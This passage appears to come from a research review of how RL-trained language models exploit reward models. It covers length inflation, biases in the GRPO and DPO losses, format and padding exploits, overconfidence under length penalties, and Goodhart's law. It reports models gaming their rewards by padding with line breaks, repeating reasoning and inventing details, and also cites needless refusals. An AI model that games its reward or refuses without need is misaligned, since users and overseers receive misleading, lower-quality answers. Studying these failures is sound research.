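*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tested what happens when the reward can adapt. A simple classifier was trained to tell expert demonstrations from the policy's own answers using eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions, and length. The policy's reward for an answer was the log of the classifier's probability that the answer was a demonstration.

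In one run, the classifier was frozen after fitting, and mean length rose from 574 tokens over the first 50 steps to 1,480 over the last 50 of 1,250. In a matched run, the classifier was repeatedly refitted to the policy's recent answers, and length rose only from 553 to 648. The expert demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. By the end of the frozen run, the classifier rated a demonstration as more expert-like than one of the policy's answers only about 8% of the time, but the policy's answers had got worse. Before this stage of training, the model beat an earlier version of itself in 79.0% of judged comparisons. After the frozen run it did so in 58.1%, and after the run with refitting, in 85.8%.

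The policy clearly exploited length here, because the classifier had learned a positive weight on length from the initial data and nothing corrected it when the policy overshot. But the experiment is weak evidence of what a policy finds first. Length was one of only eight inputs and had its own weight, whereas a preference reward model takes the whole text as input. And when Wiliński and colleagues started from the ordinary instruction-tuned model instead of one fine-tuned on the demonstrations, the frozen classifier produced no comparable growth in length.

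### Length can also fall early

If length moves early because it is easy to change, it should fall just as quickly when the reward favours short answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports this for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with a reward for factual accuracy alone. Length dropped sharply within a few steps, because writing fewer sentences was the safest way to avoid unsupported ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a similar drop when a length penalty is subtracted from the reward. At every penalty strength tested, rapid shortening dominated training and performance suffered badly.

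Singhal and colleagues ran PPO against a reward model for harmlessness whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3 among answers to the same prompt. The policy's answers didn't get longer.

These cases support the argument from ease of sampling, since policies quickly changed the length of their answers in whichever direction increased the reward. They count against the idea that training has a general, built-in tendency to make answers longer.

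*ProRL* (2026) finds the same mechanism outside chat, in a system that recommends a sequence of up to ten items. Within a few hundred steps, the policy was producing nearly identical sequences of maximum length for every user. The paper attributes this to sampled sequences differing in length far more often than in quality early in training. However, this system adds up the reward over items, so a longer sequence earns more almost by construction.

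### Runs that track several features

Showing that length moves first requires measuring something else in the same run. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) tracks length, accuracy and each part of the reward while training a model to turn word problems into optimisation programs. Compliance with the required format levelled off first, while correctness kept improving. The model's reasoning grew longer as its accuracy rose, but the programs it wrote stayed about the same length. Length therefore didn't clearly move before either format compliance or correctness. The rewards were explicit rules, including one for format, so the policy didn't have to discover a reward model's hidden preference.

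*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team working on a commercial system that measures length, formatting and emoji use after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Measurements at those points can show which stage changed a feature, but not which feature changed first within a stage.

The most precise timings come from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a judge model and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. Each run had only one such feature, so they could tell when the policy began to exploit it. They tracked two smoothed measures, the gap between the scores with and without the bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers, and defined the onset as the earliest step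 at which both had passed a threshold.

| Rewarded feature, on instruction-following tasks | Onset | Odds ratio with task success, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| A set output format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

An odds ratio above 1 means successful answers contained the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. The features associated with success came first, even though the bonus was the same for all three. The covariance rule predicts this, because the initial push on a feature depends on its covariance with the whole reward, including the part that measures real success. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the features probably differed in how often the policy used them at the start.

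Formatting took 301 steps to appear on these tasks and never appeared on a set of medical questions. But the format was a strict structure that Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A few bullets or some bold type would be much easier to produce, so this is only weak evidence that ordinary formatting doesn't come early.

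Length wasn't among the features tested. If the pattern holds for length, answers should get longer early in training when the policy's longer answers are also its more successful ones, and later when they aren't. In the first case, much of the early growth would be hard to distinguish from real improvement.

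## Could the training algorithm, and not the reward model, cause the growth?

A loss function can favour long answers even when the reward doesn't depend on length. In training on mathematics, this seems to have caused some of the growth, mainly in wrong answers and late in the run. It explains early lengthening in chat less well, because changing the reward while keeping the algorithm often stops or reverses the growth.

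### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same *advantage*, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The original version averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Without clipping, the update for $G$ answers with lengths $L_i$ and advantages $A_i$ is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}).$$

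Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the factor $1/L_i$ favours shorter answers when they are right and longer answers when they are wrong. Suppose a group contains two right answers, of 100 and 400 tokens, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores none, their advantages are +1 and −1.

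| Weight on each token | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 400 tokens | Right, 100 tokens | Right, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the answer's own length | −0.01 | −0.0025 | +0.01 | +0.0025 |
| Divided by a constant, here 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

With the original loss, each token of the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty given to each token of the short one. Training therefore favours longer continuations when an answer has already gone wrong and every continuation fails.

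It doesn't follow that answers get longer on average. Dividing by length has the same effect on a single small update as replacing the reward $A$ with $A/L$. By the covariance rule, the push on mean length is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L, A/L) = \mathbb{E}[A] - \mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[A/L].$$

The first term is zero because advantages average to zero within a group. If right and wrong answers have the same spread of lengths, the second term is zero too. In the example, the covariance is +0.56 among the wrong answers and −0.56 among the right ones, so they cancel. The argument therefore gives a better reason to expect longer wrong answers than longer answers overall.

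### Negative rewards in PPO

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about PPO in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. PPO usually spreads the final reward backwards over the answer with a decay factor $\lambda$, often 0.95. If the helper network predicts roughly the same value throughout, a token $k$ steps before the end has an advantage of $\lambda^k R$, where $R$ is the final reward minus that prediction.

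Suppose $R$ is −0.5. If the policy stops now, the end token gets the full −0.5. If it writes 50 more tokens first, the current token gets only $-0.5 \times 0.95^{50}$, or about −0.04. The policy therefore has an incentive to continue when $R$ is negative and to stop when it is positive.

Fatemi and colleagues themselves argue from the average loss per token, which is proportional to about $-R/(L(1-\lambda))$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. This comes to 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.025 for 400. Their version is less convincing, because averaging over more tokens lowers the loss regardless of why the answer is longer.

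An experiment by Fatemi and colleagues is better evidence that the training algorithm can cause the growth. They ran PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using only four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer scored −0.5. A constant reward can't favour long answers, yet the answers got longer. When they tried GRPO on four unsolvable problems, all the advantages were zero and answers shrank to under 80 tokens. They think the KL penalty caused the shrinkage, since it adds up over tokens.

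The PPO effect should fade as the helper network learns to predict failure, because $R$ then approaches zero. The effect also fits chat training poorly. In the RLCD runs by Singhal and colleagues, the average reward was 4.4 before training, so a positive $R$ should have shortened the answers, but they grew longer. The helper network might already have learned to predict rewards of about that size, but then the effect would have been small in either direction.

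### What the corrected loss changed

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops GRPO's division by length and by the group's standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, giving one point for a correct final answer. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO kept their length under control. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

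In this experiment, the biased loss therefore explains the late growth better than the early growth, and whether length comes first depends on the early growth. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO removes two terms at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it, so growth under PPO can come from the same bias.

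Other measurements suggest the effect on wrong answers is real but can be small. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. In *R²PO* (2026), on only 100 school mathematics problems, wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens early in a GRPO run to 295 later, while right answers stayed at about 212. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) strengthened the penalty on long, low-scoring answers, but wrong answers shortened only from 748 to 739 tokens in one test and from 781 to 759 in another.

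The starting model also matters. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that averaging the loss within each answer left wrong answers much longer than right ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and training was unstable. Training with the same loss was stable on a model that had already learned to write long reasoning. Early in training, the standard deviation of length among answers to the same prompt was 110% of the mean for the first model and 45% for the second, so dividing by length weighted the first model's answers much more unevenly.

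### When removing the bias makes answers longer

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the bias from the division in GRPO is "not very significant", because right and wrong answers contribute roughly equally to each update. They see a larger problem in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Its usual settings clip more wrong answers than right ones, so the right answers dominate the update and push the policy towards shorter answers.

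When only the loss changed, GRPO lengthened a vision-language model's answers and GSPO shortened them. Multiplying each answer's GSPO loss by its length, to cancel the division by length, made Qwen2.5-7B's answers longer (3,940 tokens instead of 2,611) and raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 37.3% to 41.3%. So removing a division by length curbed growth in one experiment and increased it in another, depending on whether right or wrong answers dominated the updates.

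Averaging over all the tokens in a group, another common alternative, isn't neutral either, because it gives a 400-token answer four times the total weight of a 100-token one. *EviRover* (2026) argues that this unbalances the update whenever length correlates with the advantage, and prefers to average within each answer. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) finds both methods unsatisfactory, because averaging over the group ties an answer's influence to its length, while averaging within each answer gives every answer equal weight regardless of length.

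*Ring-Zero* found that answers grew longer even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, so the growth was not confined to questions that needed it. The paper attributes this to token-level averaging. However, if the reward is simply correctness, the answers in an entirely correct group all have zero advantage, so none of them is reinforced. The growth on easy questions could therefore have spread from harder ones through shared weights, and the experiment doesn't establish that the averaging rule caused it.

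Even settings outside the loss can make answers shorter instead of longer. Nohara and colleagues first collected answers to 512 prompts at a time and updated the model on 32 prompts at a time, so the later updates used answers from an outdated policy. Answers became shorter and benchmark scores fell. When they instead collected answers to 64 prompts at a time and made a single update on each batch, answers grew steadily longer and scores did not fall.

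### DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens

DPO doesn't divide by length. Its implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of an answer:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 nats and $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.4 for a 400-token one. Because the reward is summed over tokens, small increases in the token probabilities of a long preferred answer can widen its lead considerably. If the long answer was rejected, small decreases in its token probabilities can widen the short answer's lead in the same way. Summing can therefore amplify a length preference in the data, but it doesn't by itself determine whether that preference is for long or short answers.

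Before training, DPO's implicit reward is zero for answers of every length, because DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that summing log-probabilities over tokens may favour short answers, because longer ones have lower totals, but this would matter if DPO used raw log-probabilities.

The first study of length in DPO was *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, by Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024). Preferred answers in their data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and the answers were longer still when the model was less tightly constrained to stay close to the reference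 model.

Park and colleagues link this growth to answers unlike those in the training data. The implicit reward correlates weakly with length on the training data but strongly on the policy's own samples. Some of that difference may be the same artefact as in the regression by Rafailov and colleagues. Log-ratios add up over tokens, and they are reliably positive on average only for the policy's own samples. The correlation alone doesn't prove a learned preference for length, but the doubling in length shows that the policy went well beyond its data.

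They also trained policies with a length penalty in the DPO loss. With a weak pull towards the reference, these policies wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO with a strong pull, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. Their KL divergence was also higher, which means much of the extra divergence came from changes other than length. The penalty is equivalent to reducing the reward by a fixed amount per token, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of summing over tokens from a length preference in the data.

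### Keeping the loss and changing the reward

In PPO runs by Singhal and colleagues, answers did not lengthen under a harmlessness reward model, and they got shorter under a reward model trained on length-balanced Stack Exchange data. These results are evidence against the loss being the main cause, because answers should then lengthen under almost any reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) shows a larger contrast. GRPO shortened answers almost to nothing when the reward depended only on the final outcome. Answers grew without limit when the reward was based on written criteria, but their length stayed stable when a length penalty was added to that reward.

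Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every hundred tokens. The penalties shortened answers across four random seeds, so the reward can control length even when the loss is unchanged. The penalties also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level.

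A penalty can push length either way, depending on how it enters the reward. In *TLPO* (2026), which aimed to stop models from switching to the wrong language, GRPO sharply shortened Ministral-8B's answers as soon as training began. It cut Gemma3-4B's to about three quarters of their initial length and left Qwen3-8B's stable. *TLPO* attributes the shortening to the fact that shorter answers accumulate fewer negative rewards. In the PPO argument, by contrast, a single penalty comes at the end, and a longer answer postpones it.

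Changing which answers enter the loss can also affect length. Nohara and colleagues tried to shorten answers by training only on the shortest eight of every 16, but answers grew longer. The researchers suggest that discarding the long answers stopped training from penalising the ones that were wrong.

### Best-of-n has no training loss

Best-of-n sampling is the cleanest way to separate the reward model's effect from the training algorithm's. It selects the answer the reward model scores highest without training the policy, so if the selected answers are longer than average, neither a loss function nor an optimiser can be responsible. Zhang and colleagues used it to show that a reward model alone can increase bold type and lists.

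On WebGPT, PPO added 130 tokens, while the earlier estimate for best-of-8 was about 30. The loss function didn't necessarily cause the difference, because PPO also moved the policy much further from the reference. One could measure the algorithm's own contribution by comparing length under both methods at the same proxy reward, and by training with two versions of the loss. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking any fix for reward bias under best-of-n or full policy optimisation, and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy.

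### Longer reasoning and longer text

A loss that lengthens answers may still help if the extra tokens contain useful reasoning. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers is a misleading way to test this. On one mathematics benchmark, Fatemi and colleagues found that a small reasoning model's right answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. Hard questions tend to produce both long answers and mistakes, so this gap doesn't show that length causes errors.

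Nohara and colleagues trained separate policies with length penalties of different strengths. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7% of the time with about 6,600 tokens per answer. The version trained without a penalty was right 19.5% of the time with more than 12,000. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%. Longer reasoning also made the most common answer correct on more problems, even where the average accuracy of single answers had stopped rising because they varied more.

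Fatemi and colleagues further trained the small reasoning model with PPO on eight problems it could sometimes solve. Across four benchmarks, its average response length fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, although accuracy fell on three of the four. More than half of the tokens had therefore contributed little to average accuracy.

Chat answers rarely have a fixed standard of correctness, and the judge may score longer answers higher. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on training a large reasoning model, reports that attempts to remove length bias from reward models before reinforcement learning often failed once training began. The developers therefore watched for answers getting longer without gains in task success or depth of reasoning, and adjusted the reward model when this happened.

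## When does a policy find something else first?

If verbosity comes early because longer answers need little divergence from the reference policy, carry little risk and are easy to sample, another feature should change first when longer answers stop raising the reward or hit a length limit. Published experiments include several cases like this, which fit the argument. They include almost no counterexamples, in which the reward model scores longer answers higher and the policy has room to write them, but training still changes another feature first.

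### How other features respond when length stops paying

Lamparth and colleagues describe optimisation pressure as moving to another feature when a correction removes the reward for length. The exact tilted policy doesn't always behave that way. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length $L$ and other features $\phi_k$, and that these all vary independently among the reference policy's answers. The tilting factor then splits into separate parts:

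$$e^{r/\beta} = e^{w_L L/\beta}\,\prod_k e^{w_k\phi_k/\beta}.$$

Setting $w_L$ to zero removes the first part and leaves the rest unchanged. Length returns to its original distribution, and no other feature moves further than before.

Other features do change if they correlate with length. In the example that Lamparth and colleagues use to prove their main theorem, the features follow a joint normal distribution. Removing the weight on length then changes the mean of $\phi_k$ by $-w_L\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,\phi_k)/\beta$. If confident answers tend to be short, the covariance is negative and confidence rises. With a correlation of −0.2, shortening answers by one standard deviation raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations, even if the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

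With a fixed KL budget, the policy can also move further on other features once it stops using divergence on length. If length correlated with reward at $\rho$ and the other features are independent of length, they move $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as far as before. That is 44% further at the WebGPT correlation of 0.72, but 1% further at 0.134, the highest value for the newer reward models. GRPO has a similar effect without a fixed budget, because it divides rewards by their spread.

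So when length stops paying, the argument predicts a new steepest direction, but that direction may yield very little.

### Balanced preferences on Stack Exchange

Singhal and colleagues report the clearest case of a policy that improved without writing more. They trained a policy with PPO against the length-balanced Stack Exchange reward model, and its average answer fell from 203 tokens to 148. Standard PPO raised the average to 257. Simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time, about three standard errors above an even split.

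The annotators preferred this policy's answers even though these were 109 tokens shorter on average than standard PPO's. The annotators' own bias towards length probably worked against this policy, since they had also favoured the longest of eight answers from the starting model on this dataset.

The table compares this result with results for the other policies trained on altered preference data. Each cell shows the mean length in tokens, then how often the annotators preferred the policy to standard PPO.

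| Reward model's training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| All pairs (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| All pairs plus random pairings | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

The covariance rule correctly predicts whether answers get longer or shorter for all 11 trained policies. Ten had reward models that scored longer answers higher on average, and their answers grew. The balanced Stack Exchange reward model had a correlation of −0.09, and its policy's answers shrank. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because only one of the 11 policies tested whether a negative correlation shortens answers. The rule also predicts poorly how much length changes. On RLCD, the policy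 trained on the reward model with the lowest correlation, 0.43, wrote the longest answers.

A correlation of −0.09 also seems too weak to explain a drop of 55 tokens. Even if answers to the same prompt varied in length by 60 tokens, the bell-curve approximation implies that such a drop would require more than 50 nats of divergence. At a KL coefficient of 0.04, the penalty for 50 nats is two points of reward, while standard PPO gained less than one point on this dataset. The covariance may have become more negative as the policy changed. PPO may also have contributed to the drop, because it can favour stopping early when rewards exceed the helper network's predictions.

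Singhal and colleagues suggest that the policy found "other easy non-length features", but they don't identify them or report when they changed. The random-pairings policy did about as well against standard PPO with answers of 256 tokens, so the annotators' preference didn't depend on brevity either. The balanced policy therefore shows that changing the reward can stop length from coming first, but it doesn't show what came first instead. Longer answers got no extra reward here, so this case doesn't count against the argument. Standard PPO's large non-length gain on Stack Exchange doesn't count against it either, because answers there had little room to grow.

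### A length penalty and overconfident answers

Lamparth and colleagues penalised length by 0, 4 or 8 reward points per hundred tokens. At each penalty, they trained four Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct policies for 600 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with a KL coefficient of 0.02. Each policy wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens to each prompt.

They then asked each policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. They also tested general knowledge with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

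| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
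| Right answers that became wrong after the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

(Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers given with similar confidence.)

With the 8-point penalty, answers were significantly shorter, more confident and less accurate, and confidence was a worse guide to correctness. With the 4-point penalty, answers were also significantly shorter, but the evidence of overconfidence was borderline. The runs differed only in the penalty and the random seed, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to expressed confidence, which they call harmful bias substitution.

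That conclusion resembles the idea that a policy turns to confidence, the next-easiest way to raise its reward, once length stops raising it, but accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. Without a penalty, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points. With the 8-point penalty the gap was 43 points, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points. A policy that had simply found a reward for sounding sure would not need to become less accurate. The accuracy figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

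The 8-point penalty also overcorrected for a preference for long answers, making answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The 4-point penalty is the better test of what a policy does when longer answers earn little extra reward, because it left answers at 188 tokens, close to the original 192. With that penalty, confidence was one point higher than the starting model's and accuracy was four points lower.

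Removing the length preference probably redirected little optimisation pressure to other features. On AlpacaEval prompts, this reward model's scores correlated with length at only 0.134. If the correlation is the same on UltraFeedback prompts, removing the preference would let other features move about 1% further. Overconfidence may instead be a side effect of shortening, since a policy can shorten an answer by dropping the words that express doubt. Lamparth and colleagues note that a length penalty removes this kind of hedging. They expect reward models to give the less hedged answers higher scores, because earlier work found that such models score hedged answers lower even when they are correct. They didn't test whether this reward model scored their policies' more confident answers higher.

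The experiment also does not show the order in which the changes happened. Lamparth and colleagues recorded length at every training step but measured confidence and accuracy only at the end, so confidence might have risen as soon as answers began to shorten, or long afterwards. Neither order would contradict the claim that length increases first when longer answers earn more reward, because the penalty lowered the reward for long answers.

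### Removing the preference without penalising length

A second experiment by Lamparth and colleagues comes closer to making length neutral. They tested a method by Fein and colleagues that finds the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it before the model computes a score. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected the answer that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without the correction.

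On AlpacaEval, the correction brought the correlation between length and reward closer to zero for all five models. For four of them, the new choices beat the old ones in 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons adjusted for length. For the AllenAI model, which had slightly favoured short answers before the correction, the new choices won only 46.2%.

On school mathematics, the DeBERTa model had favoured long solutions, with a correlation of 0.297 between length and score. The correction reduced that correlation to almost zero, and the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models had correlations close to zero to begin with, and their accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points or less.

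So when extra length stops raising the reward, optimisation can improve real quality next. The gains are small, though, and Fein is an author of both the method and this evaluation. Best-of-n also chooses among finished answers, so it can show which changes raise the reward sharply but not which ones a policy would learn early.

### Exploits that need no extra length

A reward model can favour many other features that don't improve an answer. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of the reward model from their GRPO runs. The auditors rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a stronger language model's judgments. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured ten that the stronger model judged unfavourably, including triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official and invented supporting details.

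These features help to separate what a reward model favours from what a policy is likely to find. A language model almost never writes triple spaces, so GRPO would seldom sample an answer containing them to reinforce. Invented details are common in small models' answers, so training could amplify them from the first step. If ease of sampling determines what a policy learns first, invented details should emerge much earlier than triple spaces, even if both earn the same reward. The audit didn't train a policy, and it cautions that a policy won't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

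Excessive caution is another possible exploit. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues ran PPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with the same kind of length penalty that Singhal and colleagues used. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, still fell late in training, and Miao and colleagues traced the drop to needless refusals. They gave examples of these refusals but didn't measure whether the penalty had made them more common. These runs are weak evidence about which exploit comes first, because longer answers earned less reward and the refusals appeared late.

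The evidence on assertive language is more ambiguous. Lamparth and colleagues cite preliminary findings by Hosking and colleagues that RLHF on a policy's own samples makes its writing sound more assertive than preference training on fixed data does, but the models compared also differed in origin and training data. In the GRPO runs without a length penalty, stated confidence hardly changed in 600 steps, while mean length rose by 12 tokens. This fits the idea that length changes before confidence, although a stated probability is not the same as an assertive tone, and stated confidence might have changed in a longer run.

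### Format rewards that reach their maximum first

When developers reward a format explicitly, policies often satisfy it before they become more accurate. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, to answer questions about charts, with rewards that a program could calculate. The format reward was one point if an answer had the required sections and tags, and zero otherwise. Other rewards covered the final answer, the chart type, the reconstructed data table and how similar the reasoning was to a worked example.

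The format reward reached its maximum very early and then barely changed. Accuracy rose gradually and levelled off after about 60,000 steps, roughly halfway through training. The rewards for the data table and the reasoning levelled off at around the same time.

Ease of sampling can explain the difference. The prompt spelled out the format, and the same format applied to every question, so an update on one chart helped with all the others. Reading the height of a particular bar is a more specific skill. The format reward also had little influence on training once the policy had mastered the format. With four answers per question, 87.5% of groups contain both passes and failures when half of all answers follow the format, but only 4% do when 99% of answers follow it.

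However, the curves from Sinha and colleagues show only that the format reward reached its maximum first, not that it started rising first. A model that already followed the format most of the time could reach that maximum after a very small change. The paper also reports that all the rewards improved greatly in early training, so accuracy was rising while the format reward approached its maximum.

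Following the format didn't guarantee better answers either. Sinha and colleagues trained another policy with only the format, length and accuracy rewards. It scored higher than the untrained model given the same structured prompt on four of six benchmarks, and lower on the other two. Its accuracy on ChartFC, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 58.6%, compared with 69.2% for the untrained model.

The policy still exploited length here. A separate rule gave one point for answers of 150 to 400 tokens, so extra length increased the reward only up to a limit. Sinha and colleagues found that models sometimes met this rule by adding strings of line breaks or repeating the same reasoning step. They usually saw these exploits early in training, and some runs collapsed and never recovered. To prevent this, they gave half a point from 100 tokens upwards, so that answers would lengthen gradually, and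 no points to answers with more than five line breaks in a row.

Padding of this kind is easy partly because the rule counts tokens regardless of their content. A learned reward model may lower the score for repetition, which makes the same exploit riskier. These runs therefore show how quickly a policy can exploit an explicit rule for length or format, but they are weaker evidence about preferences that a policy must discover from a reward model's scores.

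### Was length ever available and passed over?

The closest candidate for such a policy comes from experiments by Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, in which a frozen classifier caused runaway length in one policy but not in another. The second policy started from the ordinary instruction-tuned model and had room to write more. If the classifier scored its longer answers higher, the policy did not use an available way to increase its reward.

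It is unclear whether the classifier rewarded longer answers, because the weight it gave to length depended on the starting policy's own answers. If the instruction-tuned model already wrote longer answers than the experts did, a classifier fitted to those answers would have favoured shorter ones, and the argument would then predict the absence of runaway growth.

The GRPO runs without a length penalty are a weaker example of a policy finding something else first. Answers grew 6% longer, while the share of right answers that the policy abandoned after an objection fell from 65% to 58%. Answers could have grown longer still, at least on average, but the correlation between length and reward was probably low. The policy may therefore have become better at keeping right answers after an objection before it became wordier. Lamparth and colleagues measured how often the policy abandoned right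 answers only at the end of training, and their figure for the starting model has no margin of error.

Even a clear case would be open to dispute, because anyone could claim afterwards that whatever changed first must have been an easier way to raise reward. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure how strongly each feature correlates with reward among the reference policy's answers before training begins. Singhal and colleagues did this only for length. On Stack Exchange, length's correlation with reward was 0.55, so another feature could have correlated more strongly, but their measurements can't show whether one did.

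## Which variants of Goodhart's law does verbosity illustrate?

A preference for length can mislead training in several ways, only some of which make answers worse. Early verbosity looks mostly *regressional*. Length raises the score without improving quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score. Answers are more likely to get worse later, once they are much longer than those the reward model was trained on, which is the *extremal* variant. Length is also a standard example of the *causal* variant, but training runs provide little evidence for it.

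### One law, four mechanisms

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but sees only a metric, and who accepts only states where the metric is above a threshold. In RLHF, the goal is the gold reward and the metric is the proxy reward.

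- *Regressional*: the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise.
- *Extremal*: selection moves into a region where the observed relation between metric and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the regulator intervenes to raise the metric in a way that doesn't raise the goal.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with different goals, takes advantage of the regulator's metric.

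A single answer rarely shows which variant of Goodhart's law is at work, because the variants describe relations across many answers. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a 22-word description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The single random draw, a longer ramble about clams, scored lowest on both rewards, and the best of 30,000, a sentence about potholes, scored highest on both. These last two results don't fit the pattern that the sponge and tornado answers suggest, in which verbosity beats a good short answer.

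### Length as noise in the score

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with proxy reward $s$ then has an expected gold reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

On WebGPT, length accounted for about 52% of the variance in reward among answers to one prompt. If we generously assume that the other 48% is true quality and that length is unrelated to quality, an answer that scores two points above average is only 0.96 points better than average, and length supplies the other 1.04. With a newer reward model that has a length correlation of 0.134, an answer with the same score would be 1.96 points better.

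The ratio of variances can't be negative, so in this model the gold reward always rises with the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall. They concluded that either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

Independent noise of any shape can't make best-of-n or exact tilting push the average gold reward below the reference policy's. Of two answers with the same error, the better one scores higher, so a rule that favours high scores also favours better answers on average. Both methods can still lose earlier gains, depending on the tail of the noise.

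### Heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if

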